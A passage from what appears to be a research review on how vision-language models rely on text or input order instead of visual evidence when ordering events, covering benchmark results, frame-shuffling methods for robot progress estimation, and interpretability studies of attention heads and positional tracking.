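| Humans | 94.9% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 72.4% | 9.3% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 27.8% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.4% | 23.0% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
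| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 17.2% | 20.5% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

When the models answered wrongly, they chose the expected answer 56 to 70 percent of the time, about twice the one-third rate of a random pick among the wrong options. On the rearranged videos, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below the 25 percent that guessing would give. If the models only had trouble perceiving the videos, they would score at chance, so something was biasing them against the right answer.

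Because the last column counts only errors, a model that makes few errors can look as bad as one that makes many. GPT-5-nano recognised more than half of the black videos, but when it was wrong about them, it chose the expected step slightly more often than the other five models did (73.7 percent of its errors). Multiplying this percentage by the error rate gives a fairer comparison. GPT-5-nano gave the expected answer to about 32 percent of all questions about black videos, and the other models to between 58 and 64 percent.

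The black videos are the closest this test comes to giving the models only the descriptions, and they suggest that the text alone is enough to produce the expected answer. But they are an imperfect substitute for having no video. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer for 72.4 percent of the unrelated videos but only 9.3 percent of the black ones, and lengthening the black video from 10 to 45 seconds lowered its refusal rate on the black ones to 1.0 percent. GPT-5-nano, which receives a fixed number of frames, hardly changed, whereas Gemini receives more frames as the video gets longer.

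Sethuraman and colleagues don't state whether they shuffled the options, so it is unclear whether the models answered from their knowledge of cooking or from the order of the options. The one prompt they print in full, from their measurements inside a model, lists the steps of an omelette in recipe order: beat the eggs, pour them into the pan, cook and fold, serve. The question is which action comes last. A model would answer "serve" whether it knew how to make an omelette or just took the last item on the list. If the benchmark's own questions look like this, its figures for expected answers combine a text prior with order leakage. The questions about whole sequences are less exposed to this problem because each option is a complete sequence, but the expected sequence could still have the same letter every time.

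A similar uncertainty affects an experiment in *What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave three commercial models videos, each with a lettered list of its events, and asked them to write the letters in the order the events appeared. The videos came from two collections, MECD and HiREST, and had three to six events each. The researchers first removed words such as "then" from the descriptions, since these could give the order away. Each model saw every video in its original form and with its events rearranged, and an answer counted only if the whole sequence was right.

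| Model and collection | Original video | Rearranged video | Biased ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MECD | 37.6% | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MECD | 32.6% | 2.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o, MECD | 40.8% | 2.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HiREST | 26.7% | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, HiREST | 25.3% | 2.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o, HiREST | 35.8% | 1.7% | 83.5% |

Models order some videos correctly in the original version but wrongly after the rearrangement. The biased ratio is the share of these videos for which a model wrote exactly the same sequence both times. For GPT-4o on MECD, the figures imply that this happened with at least 31 percent of all videos. The order of events in the video can't have determined those answers.

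Ahn and colleagues attribute them to prior knowledge of how such events usually go. Their example is a campfire video with the events A (arrange stones), B (light pine needles) and C (observe the ashes). GPT-4o answered A, B, C both for the original video and for a version with A and C swapped. But the events were also listed in that order. Ahn and colleagues don't say how they ordered the lists in the full experiment, and they report no run with the descriptions alone.

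The scores on the original videos limit how much copying could explain. If every list was in the correct order, copying it would always have given the right answer for the original video. The models got 25 to 41 percent of these videos right, so they can't have copied more often than that. If the lists were shuffled, a copied list would match the original video by luck at most one time in six. Copying alone then couldn't have produced these scores, and the case for prior knowledge would be much stronger.

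### Crossing the order of the list with the order of the video

Both uncertainties have the same remedy, which is to change the order of the list and the order of the video independently. Take the omelette again, with the usual order beat, pour, cook, serve. The tester prepares a second version of the video that shows cook, serve, beat, pour, and a second version of the list that reads pour, beat, serve, cook. No step has the same place in any two of these three orders. The two videos and two lists make four combinations, and each source of an answer predicts a particular sequence:

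| Video | List | Answer from the video | Answer from knowledge of the recipe | Answer copied from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | beat, pour, cook, serve | beat, pour, cook, serve | beat, pour, cook, serve |
| Usual | Rearranged | beat, pour, cook, serve | beat, pour, cook, serve | pour, beat, serve, cook |
| Rearranged | Usual | cook, serve, beat, pour | beat, pour, cook, serve | beat, pour, cook, serve |
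| Rearranged | Rearranged | cook, serve, beat, pour | beat, pour, cook, serve | pour, beat, serve, cook |

When the video and the list both follow the usual order, the video, knowledge of the recipe and the list all lead to the same answer, so the test can't show which one the model used. Rearranging only the video, as in the campfire example, shows whether the model uses the video, but can't distinguish relying on knowledge from copying the list. Rearranging only the list shows whether the model copies its order. When both are rearranged, each source leads to a different answer. This also holds for questions about a single step, since the last action would be "pour" according to the video, "serve" according to the recipe and "cook" according to the list.

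Suppose two models each see 100 omelette videos in all four combinations. Both follow the video 50 times and give some other wrong sequence 5 times. Model X uses its knowledge of the recipe 40 times and copies the list 5 times, and Model Y does the reverse. Their numbers of correct answers are:

| Video | List | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 95 | 95 |
| Usual | Rearranged | 90 | 55 |
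| Rearranged | Usual | 50 | 50 |
| Rearranged | Rearranged | 50 | 50 |

Model X needs to rely less on cooking knowledge, whereas most of Model Y's errors with the rearranged video come from copying the order of the list. A tester who always kept the list in recipe order would miss this difference, because both models would score 95 and 50. With the usual video, rearranging the list lowers accuracy by the number of copied answers (5 for Model X and 40 for Model Y). When the list is already rearranged, also rearranging the video lowers accuracy by the number of answers based on knowledge (40 for Model X and 5 for Model Y).

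These subtractions assume that each model uses its sources equally often in all four combinations, which may not be true. For instance, a list in recipe order could cue the recipe and increase a model's use of prior knowledge. As a check, the tester can directly count the expected and copied sequences among the wrong answers in the last combination.

The question has to be about the order shown in the video, since otherwise "beat, pour, cook, serve" is a sensible answer about omelettes. The sample answer, if there is one, should match none of the three orders, and the letters should not run alphabetically down the list. Running both lists with a blank video would also test the descriptions alone. Any preference for "beat, pour, cook, serve" that remained after the list was rearranged would then come from the text prior.

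### Events with no usual order

Another approach is to remove the usual order altogether. Ahn and colleagues did this in a benchmark called VECTOR, whose videos join short clips of unrelated actions, such as diving, stretching and playing chess. The prompt lists 20 possible actions with the letters A to T, and the model has to name the four or eight that appear, in order. The table shows how many of the actions in four-clip videos each model named at all, and how often it got the entire sequence right:

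| | Actions named, four clips | Exact sequence, four clips | Exact sequence, eight clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.3% | 78.0% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 81.1% | 23.0% | 0.3% |
| Video-LLaMA2 7B | 75.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o got 80 percent of the four-clip sequences right, but only about 2 percent of the rearranged instructional videos. The instructional events are harder to tell apart, as its 41 percent on the original MECD videos shows. Still, GPT-4o can follow the order of four clips when nothing suggests a different order, so its failure on the rearranged videos, where something does suggest one, isn't simply an inability to perceive order. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, so the contrast is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a measure of current ability.

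Video-LLaMA2 7B named three quarters of the actions but almost never got the sequence right. It may have recognised the clips and then written the actions in the order of the candidate list. A model that did this with all four clips would name every action but get the sequence right only one time in 24, or about 4 percent. Counting how often its answer letters ran in alphabetical order would test this explanation, but the published scores don't include this count. The model could also have copied the order of the sample answer in the prompt.

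Song and colleagues kept real stories in TempVS but removed questions that could be answered from the text alone. They gave three language models the questions about sentences without the pictures and discarded each question that at least two of them answered correctly. A model with the same text prior should therefore score below chance on the remaining questions. On the task of ordering a story's sentences, the best model, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, scored 86.3 percent, close to the human score of 89.3 percent. GPT-4o scored 61.5 percent, and many small models scored near the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options.

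InternVL2.5-78B-MPO matched every sentence to its picture in only 25.9 percent of the stories, and it ordered the sentences correctly in 96.4 percent of those. In the other stories, it may still have used the pictures to find the order. The four wrong options are random shuffles of five sentences, so only about one in five starts with the correct sentence. A model that recognises just the first picture can rule out most of them.

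### Judging an order that the text asserts

TempVS also includes statements about two events, which the model has to call true or false by looking at the pictures. The false version of each statement swaps the events and keeps the rest of the wording. From the average accuracy of the five best models, one can work out how often they accepted each kind of statement:

| How the statement expresses the order | Accepted when true | Accepted when false | Difference |
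|---|---|---|---|
| "before" | 67.8% | 40.3% | 27.5 points |
| "then" | 71.5% | 49.5% | 22.0 points |
| "after" | 67.2% | 48.0% | 19.2 points |
| "earlier" | 74.8% | 61.5% | 13.3 points |
| Two sentences with no time word | 72.9% | 65.6% | 7.3 points |

When only the order of two sentences indicated the order of events, the models answered "true" almost as often when the pictures contradicted that order as when they matched it. This could mean that the models followed the order of the text over that of the images, or that they treated the sentences as separate facts with no claim about time. In the second case, "true" is a reasonable answer, because both events do occur in the pictures. The pictures affected the answers much more when the statements used "before" to make the order explicit.

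The models also did slightly better with "before" and "then", which put events in the order they happened, than with "after" and "earlier", which reverse it. Song and colleagues call this an iconicity effect and note that human readers show it too. With "after", the models still accepted more true statements than false ones, the reverse of what they would have done if they had treated the first event mentioned as the first to happen.

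Models can be less likely to reject a false order of events when the speaker claims authority. Sethuraman and colleagues tested this with false claims from a self-described expert. When the claims reversed the order of two events, humans rejected 96.2 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 81.4 percent, and the other models rejected between 26 and 44 percent. The test contains no matching true claims, so the models may fail partly because they tend to agree with any claim.

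### When the frames don't show the order

In all these tests, the pictures contain the answer. When pictures don't show the order of events, any order the model gives must come from somewhere else. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 579 pairs of actions in real videos. Each pair had four sets of frames, and the model was asked which action came first, with the option to answer "unclear". In one case, four frames show a lamp off and a notebook closed, and later the lamp on and the notebook open, but nothing in between. Adding two frames from the middle shows which change came first, but adding two from near the start and end doesn't.

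Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly when it had the middle frames, but without them it wrongly gave the lamp as first. A version of the same model that reasons before answering replied that the order was unclear. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness across 16 configurations of openly available models. When the frames established the order, the best of these were nearly as accurate as three commercial models. When the frames didn't, the open models correctly withheld an answer at most 83 percent of the time, and only two configurations exceeded 70 percent. All three commercial models reached at least 90 percent.

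The open models withheld an answer mostly when the frames showed neither action, which is the condition closest to having the descriptions alone. When the frames showed evidence of one or both actions, most of these models gave an order. The withholding differs from the results with black cooking videos, where most models named a step even though nothing was visible. One likely reason is the prompt, which includes a warning that the actions may not have occurred and an instruction not to infer their order from typical routines.

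The unsupported answers were not all copied from the question. Feng and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the letters A and B between the two actions. A model that always chose A would match the true order in exactly half of these queries, but the unsupported answers matched it more often than chance. The models must have drawn on something related to the events, such as knowledge of routines or clues in the remaining frames. A preference for one letter could still explain some of the answers, and the share of pairs in which a model chose the same letter both times would set an upper limit on how many.

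## What happens when the images themselves arrive in order?

A VLM normally receives the frames of a video in the order the camera recorded them. If the question is how far a robot has progressed, the order of the frames itself gives information about the answer, so a model can appear to judge progress when it is only counting frames.

In the simplest case, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoTSR++*, asked VLMs which of two images of a task was closer to the task's goal, and presented each pair in both orders. If the original order runs from less to more complete, a model that always picks the second image gets every original pair right and every swapped pair wrong. Yang and colleagues found that input order substantially biased the answers of representative VLMs.

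With longer sequences, the same shortcut produces steadily rising numbers, as Ma and colleagues found with robot videos. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames to prevent this. It is the best-documented case of shuffling used as a remedy and not only as a test.

### How Generative Value Learning works

The "value" in the name is the share of the task that the robot has completed. In an expert demonstration with *T* frames, Ma and colleagues assume steady progress, so frame *t* has the value *t*/*T*. The method has five steps:

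1. Software takes 30 frames from the video.
2. It places the first frame at the top of the prompt as the initial scene, with the statement that the task is 0 percent complete there.
3. It shuffles the frames to be judged and numbers them in their new order. The prompt includes a warning that the order is random.
4. The VLM describes each frame and then gives a completion percentage, with all the frames and its own earlier answers available to it.
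5. The software puts the percentages back in time order and calculates their rank correlation with time.

The first frame shows which way the video runs. Many videos also make sense backwards, so without that frame, the shuffled frames of a robot folding a dress could equally come from a robot unfolding one.

Ma and colleagues call the final score Value-Order Correlation (VOC). If no two frames have the same percentage, Spearman's formula for it is

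$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{t} d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of frames and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the difference between a frame's place in time and its place when the frames are ranked by percentage. The score is 1 if the percentages rise with time throughout, −1 if they fall throughout, and 0 on average for random guesses.

The model needs the other frames for comparison, but it doesn't need them in order. On one large robot dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.74 with the full method and −0.08 when it evaluated each frame on its own.

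### An example with five frames

Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf. Frame 1 shows the arm at rest, frame 2 the hand at the cup, frame 3 the cup in the air, frame 4 the cup in front of the shelf and frame 5 the cup on it. Reasonable progress estimates are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. If the frames are shown in time order, a model can produce those numbers either by recognising the stages or by just counting upwards.

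Now the tester keeps frame 1 as the anchor and presents the others in the order 4, 2, 5, 3. The counting model again writes 25, 50, 75, 100, which now gives 25 percent to frame 4 and 100 percent to frame 3. Back in time order, the results are:

| Model and order of the frames | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, time order | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1 |
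| Recognises the stages, shuffled | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1 |
| Counts upwards, shuffled | 0 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

The correlation covers only frames 2 to 5, because the prompt gives the value of frame 1. Including frame 1 would raise the counting model's score from 0 to 0.5. This increase is much smaller with 30 frames.

A score near zero doesn't prove that a model is counting, since random guesses also average zero. The tester can distinguish the two by correlating the percentages with the frames' positions in the input. That correlation is 1 for a counting model and about 0 for a guessing one. Agreement with the list serves the same purpose in the caption test.

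A high score isn't always a good sign either. If the robot drops the cup after frame 3, an accurate model might output 0, 25, 50, 20, 10, which has a rank correlation of only 0.1 with frame order. The counting model would still score 1 if the frames were in time order. VOC therefore measures the quality of a model's estimates only on videos known to show steady progress, because a good model should often score low on other videos.

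### What the shuffle changed

Ma and colleagues used this difference to detect failed attempts. A simulated two-armed robot made 1,000 attempts at each of six tasks and succeeded about half the time. When they classified an attempt as a success if its VOC exceeded 0.5, they were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when they asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, the scores of successful and failed attempts had largely the same distribution, so no threshold could have separated them well.

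Another test paired the videos of 13 tasks with each of the 13 task descriptions. A model that attends to the task should report little progress on "close the laptop" when the robot is folding a dress. With shuffled frames, the matching description produced the highest VOC for nine of the tasks. With frames in time order, VOC was high whichever description was used. This is strong evidence that the rising progress estimates came from the frame order, because changing the task description should have changed them.

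The scores also depend on whether the model gives a usable answer. Ma and colleagues used VOC to rank robot datasets by quality, and RoboNet, a collection of largely unguided robot movements, came near the bottom with −0.85. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini, it scored 0.24. The two models differed mainly in how often they refused to answer or departed from the required format, which produced a cluster of scores at −1. Much of RoboNet's low score may therefore reflect missing answers. Random ordering would average around zero, and a model that misjudged the frames would have to put them almost exactly backwards to reach −0.85.

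Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *OpenGVL*, repeated the method with more models. They first gave the commercial models unshuffled frames and saw the same reliance on time order, so they shuffled the frames in all further tests. Each average in the table covers 50 videos, with 15 frames per video and no solved examples:

| Model | NYU doors | Berkeley MVP | CMU Stretch | NYU Franka |
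|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

With this many frames and videos, random guesses would usually average within about 0.08 of zero. The smallest model was therefore no better than chance on any dataset, and even Qwen2.5-VL-32B was no better on two of them. Shuffling can stop a model from getting credit for counting, but it can't make the model able to recognise progress.

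### Training on shuffled frames

That ability can come from training. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM on clips from expert videos, with the first frame fixed and the others shuffled. The model had to rank the shuffled frames by progress, and its reward was the correlation between its ranking and the true order. Always ranking later positions higher would have earned zero reward on average.

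On eight levels of Catrap, a puzzle game for the Game Boy, the untrained model's correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.04. Training on level 4 raised the correlation on that level to 0.91, and training on level 3 raised the correlation on that level to 0.66. Training on recordings of other games raised the correlations on the eight levels to between 0.18 and 0.75, so part of the skill carried over to games the model had not seen.

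Maksyuta and colleagues then used the model's scores as the only reward for a second model that learned to play. It completed level 2 in 100 percent of attempts, level 4 in 72 percent and level 6 in 32 percent. With scores from the untrained model, which amounts to using GVL, the figures were 47, 0 and 4 percent.

But a model trained this way learns which frames look later in an expert's video, and a frame that looks later isn't always closer to the goal. Maksyuta and colleagues tested this with videos that ran forwards and backwards in a loop, so that nothing was achieved overall. The total reward kept rising when they scored the loop in one-second pieces, but levelled off or fell with pieces of three to five seconds. The anchor may partly explain the rise. Within a very short piece, any movement takes the scene further from its first frame, and a model could rank frames by that distance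 whether or not the movement helped.

### When time order does better and still fails

Shuffling doesn't always improve the estimates. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, gave Qwen3.6-27B a GVL-style prompt, with the frames either in time order or shuffled except for the first. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they included every frame of each video. They compared the two orders on short simulated videos, averaging 32 frames, of a robot arm moving one of two objects. The instruction named either that object or the other one.

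Time order did better on these videos, with a VOC of 0.637 for the correct instruction. With the wrong instruction, the estimates rose during only 10 percent of the video's length, so not every model produces steadily rising numbers regardless of the task. A high VOC doesn't rule out a similar failure, though. Robometer, a model trained specifically to estimate robot progress, had a VOC of 0.983 on the same videos, but its estimates rose during 76 percent of the videos' length even when the instruction named the wrong object.

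Hu and colleagues then used the estimates to choose training data for a simulated robot. They had 4,096 recordings of longer household tasks, averaging 390 frames each, and nearly half showed failed attempts. They kept only the ten-action stretches over which estimated progress rose, and trained the robot to imitate those.

| Order of the frames | No change in estimate | Rise | Fall | Success after training |
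|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time order | 95.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled | 70.5% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 34.1% |
| No selection, all stretches kept | – | – | – | 44.2% |

The estimates from time order were useless here because they were almost completely flat, rather than always rising. A likely reason is that neighbouring frames in a long video are nearly identical, so a model that writes hundreds of percentages in a row can easily repeat the last one. Shuffling separates those frames and breaks up the repetition.

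The shuffled estimates did not provide a useful signal. They fell almost exactly as often as they rose, which is what random fluctuation would produce, and the robot did worse than with no selection. The small amount of data kept doesn't fully explain this, because two specialised progress models kept slightly less and led to success rates of 38.6 and 41.5 percent.

Time order can be better on one test and useless on the other because VOC measures the overall trend in the estimates, whereas the training depends on estimates of what each small step contributed. Suppose a model is shown a successful video of 390 frames and outputs 0 percent for the first half and 100 percent for the second. If tied frames share their average rank, the correlation with time is 0.87, a very good score. But only 10 of the 380 possible stretches of ten actions cross the jump, so the selection keeps less than 3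 percent of the data.

The videos also differ. In the short ones, every frame advances the task that the correct instruction names, so a model that relies on time order gets the trend right. The long ones contain mistakes and repeated attempts, where time order is a poor guide.

Shuffling the frames removes a shortcut but also information. In a single frame, a robot's fingers may seem to hold a cup when the grip is loose. If the cup rises in the next frames, the grip was good. A model that sees the same frames in random order may not be able to tell whether the cup rose after this attempt or an earlier one. Some actions, such as stirring and wiping, consist mostly of repeated positions, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their score works poorly for these.

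A prompt can also keep time order but limit how the model can use it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt for Gemini models that presents only the previous and current moments and the previous progress estimate. It also states that this estimate may be wrong and that progress can go up or down. Keeping the two moments in order preserves the direction of movement, but a model could still favour the second image. The swapped pairs of Yang and colleagues would reveal that bias.

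### Does the order of the frames matter to the answer?

Shuffling can also serve purely as a test. If a model answers questions about a video equally well with its frames shuffled, it may not be using their order. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, made 41 such comparisons with four openly available models and versions of them with further training. Each model received eight frames in true order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames. One of the three test sets had 105 questions about what would have happened in simulated collisions if something had been different:

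| Model | True order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% | 67.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after training on such questions | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

The three original models benefited from the frames but not from the frames' order. Across all the tests, 38 of the 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of true order included zero. At the 95 percent level, about two intervals would exclude zero by chance even if order never mattered, so the three exceptions are weak evidence that it did.

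These results don't prove that order had no effect. The median interval was 10.2 points wide, so many of the comparisons could have missed an advantage of several points. Gains on some questions may also have cancelled losses on others, as they did with reordered answer options. Many questions may also be answerable without knowing the order of the frames. For example, if one frame shows a whole egg and another shows it frying, it's clear which came first however the frames are arranged.

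Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, used claims for which order is essential. Each test item has a true claim about three events, such as "First A. Then B. Finally C.", and five false claims with the same events in other orders. The model judges each claim separately, and the score is the probability that a true claim gets a higher rating than a false one, with 50 percent as chance. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

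| Source of the videos | No video | With video | After training | After training with random order labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-GQA, everyday scenes | 52.8% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 50.3% |
| Charades, household actions | 55.8% | 71.6% | 81.8% | 51.2% |
| CLEVRER, simulated collisions | 53.7% | 86.7% | 92.4% | 47.6% |

The training used pairs of claims that differed only in order, with labels taken from the known order of video segments. When Choi and colleagues replaced those labels with random ones, the scores fell to about chance, so the improvement came from learning about order rather than from practice with the format.

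Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVRER videos. Shuffling the frames didn't lower its accuracy on the questions about collisions, but it was far better at telling a true order of collisions from a false one when it had the video than when it didn't. Whether a model appears to use temporal information therefore depends heavily on the question.

Choi and colleagues also looked for information about order inside the model before training. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on everyday videos, and it scored 62 percent at separating true claims from reordered ones. The score dropped substantially when they shuffled or removed the frames, which suggests that the information came from their order. This result doesn't show that the model used the information when it judged the claims.

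Reversing the frames makes a sharper test than shuffling them. Suppose a judge has to separate "A, then B" from "B, then A" and scores 80 percent on ordinary videos. The score after each change, always measured against the original order of events, depends on what the judge relies on:

| What the judge relies on | True order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the frames | 80% | about 50% | about 20% |
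| Signs within single frames, such as a fried egg | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wording of the claims | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the score falls to 50 percent after shuffling, that could also mean the jumbled video confused the judge. A score well below 50 percent after reversal is much harder to explain by confusion, because the judge must be following the frames to prefer the opposite order so consistently. A blank video separates the last two rows of the table, since only a judge that relies on wording would keep its score.

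Reversing a video is a useful test only if the reversed version is believable. Sadhu and Cooper recommend examples in which reordering the events changes the correct answer and both versions show something that could happen. A video of a person putting on a coat would qualify, because the reversed version shows someone taking it off. If a video of an egg frying were reversed, a model could detect that it was running backwards and still give the original order.

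## Why would a model follow the text's order when it can see the image?

To match four photographs with four captions, a model has to keep track of its place, find the next photograph and recognise what it shows. If recognition fails or has too little influence on the answer, the model can still produce 1, 2, 3, 4 by counting the answers it has already written. Researchers have traced parts of this process inside VLMs. Their experiments suggest how a model could follow the order of a list, but they did not directly observe one doing so.

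### How a model keeps its place in an image

Each layer of the language model inside a VLM contains several attention heads, and each head separately selects certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. Researchers use activation patching to find out what a head contributes. They run the model on two different inputs, copy the head's output from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

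Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, tested Qwen2-VL-7B on an image of two coloured shapes, say a red square and a blue circle. The prompt was an unfinished caption that named the square and stopped just before the circle. The researchers replaced the outputs of certain attention heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, with those from a run in which the two shapes had swapped places. This pushed the model towards saying "red" again. The heads had evidently carried the next object's position and not its appearance, and the model then described the object at that position. A second group of heads, in layers 21 to 27, retrieved the information about that object.

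In another experiment, the model had to give the colour of one of four shapes in a two-by-two grid. When Assouel and colleagues swapped the internal position codes of two shapes, the model gave the colour of the wrong one 93 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the pair.

These codes are less distinct when objects look alike. Given a grid of 16 objects and a caption that left one out, the model correctly described the missing object 79 percent of the time when the objects had distinctive colours and shapes, and 59 percent when they shared them. Replacing the weak position code with an average one from the easier images raised accuracy on the harder images to 70 percent. A model that confuses two similar bicycles may therefore be mixing up their positions as well as their appearance.

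In such cases, even a slight preference for the order of the list could settle the answer. As a simplified model, suppose that each caption gets a score for a given photograph and that its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The image adds *v* to the right caption, and the order of the list adds *b* to the caption in the photograph's own place. After a derangement, when these are two different captions,

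$$\frac{P(\text{right caption})}{P(\text{caption in the same place})} = e^{\,v-b}$$

Suppose the preference for list order stays fixed at *b* = 1. If the image shows a distinctive lighthouse, with image evidence worth *v* = 3, the right caption is about seven times as likely as the other. The caption in the same place in the list becomes more likely than the right one if the image shows an ambiguous bicycle, with evidence worth only *v* = 0.5.

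### Heads that move from panel to panel

*Gaze Heads* looked for heads whose attention moves with the description. The researchers showed Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked about each panel in turn, measured how strongly each of the model's 1,152 heads attended to the panel in question, and kept the top 100. While the model narrated a whole strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

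That is only a correlation, so the researchers blocked the 100 heads from attending to all but one panel and asked the model what was happening in the strip. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. Applying the same restriction to 100 randomly chosen heads did not redirect the answer, and applying it to all 1,152 heads turned the output into nonsense.

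In one demonstration, the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, to panels 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 and 6. The model's descriptions followed the switches, but it kept numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the matching task the number is the answer, so numbering that continues in order regardless of which panel the model is attending to would produce exactly the copied sequence. However, this was a single run, and the researchers caused the mismatch by switching the target themselves.

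*Gaze Heads* also helps to explain how a model follows a requested order. The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between prompts for normal and reverse reading. Adding this average difference to a normal run, anywhere in layers 20 to 28, made the model read backwards. They tried the same method for all 720 orders of six panels, but only full reversal gave strong control (91.3 percent). Since the model does follow the other orders when told to, it presumably uses the instruction to find each next panel rather than entering a general state for an order such as 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5.

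### The cursor

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* studied how a model chooses the next item. In its main test, Qwen3-VL-8B saw a strip of six panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and had to list the letters inside a given shape, such as every heart. It listed them from left to right unless told otherwise.

To do that, the model needs a record of its progress, and there are several forms this could take. The researchers took a run in which the model had just written the letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied its internal state at the last comma into a second run, which had written nothing and whose hearts were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. Each kind of record predicts a different next answer:

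| What the copied state records | Next letter comes from |
|---|---|
| Two letters written | panel 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 finished | panel 1 |
| Everything up to panel 4 finished | panel 6 |

When the researchers copied the model's state at layer 20, the answer came from panel 6 in 98.4 percent of cases. The model was storing a position in the image, which they call a cursor. But when they copied the state at layers 13 to 18, the answer came from panel 3 in 78 to 91 percent of cases, so the model had counted its answers before it computed the position.

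A model needs only the count to write 1, 2, 3, 4. The cursor, which ties progress to the image, was much less reliable in small models. It determined the answer in at most 22 percent of cases in the 2-billion-parameter model and 53 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 100 percent in the largest, which has 32 billion. The count worked in 100 percent of cases even in the smallest model. Small models may therefore rely on counting more often, but the experiment doesn't test that, and the smallest model was also poor at the listing task itself.

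Two variations make the experiment more like the case of the four photographs. In the first, the six panels were separate images, and the model listed their letters in the right order 97.0 percent of the time. The cursor test gave 83.0 percent. All six images were the same size, so the model could have been either counting images or measuring its position in the sequence of tokens.

In the second, there was no image. The prompt described the panels in sentences ("Panel 1: a star with the letter G"), and the model listed the right letters 89 percent of the time. Copying the state at a comma made it skip an item in 86 percent of cases, nearly as often as with pictures (91.0 percent). The researchers found 16 heads that set the cursor in these text lists, and 7 of them also set it for images. A VLM thus tracks its position in a written list in much the same way as in a row of pictures.

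This is the most direct hint of how order leakage could arise. If the cursor moved down the list of captions instead of along the photographs, the answers would follow the list's order. However, none of the interventions described here created that conflict, because each gave the model only one order to follow, either from the picture or from the text. There is also some evidence that such a mix-up would not happen easily. The cursor has a different internal code for each layout, and the codes for a single row had no effect on a grid, where codes fitted to grids worked 98.8 percent of the time. The codes for places in a caption list and places in a row of photographs may be just as distinct.

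Text can set the direction of the cursor. When the researchers added an instruction to list the letters from right to left, 16 heads read it, and blocking those heads from the instruction restored the left-to-right order in 98.4 percent of lists. This doesn't show that a bare list of captions has the same effect, since it contains no instruction about order, but the experiment could easily be repeated with a caption list. If blocking a small set of heads from that list stopped a model from writing 1, 2, 3, 4 but left its recognition intact, that would be causal evidence of order leakage.

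The default order also depends on the picture. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* credits Assouel and colleagues with finding that VLMs list the objects in a grid row by row, like text on a page. With shapes scattered over a blank canvas, the same rule reproduced 79.7 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's lists. In photographs, however, the larger of two objects came first in 70.8 percent of pairs and the one further left in only 53.1 percent, and mirroring the photograph reversed 13.4 percent of pairs. A tester who sees a model list things in an unexpected order should therefore check the image before blaming the prompt.

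### Information that never arrives and information that loses

A model that follows the text may have failed to extract the relevant information from the image, or may have extracted it but given more weight to something else. Sethuraman and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases inside Qwen models. They mainly used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the model's internal values. If a probe succeeds, the fact is present in an accessible form at the stage of processing where those values occur.

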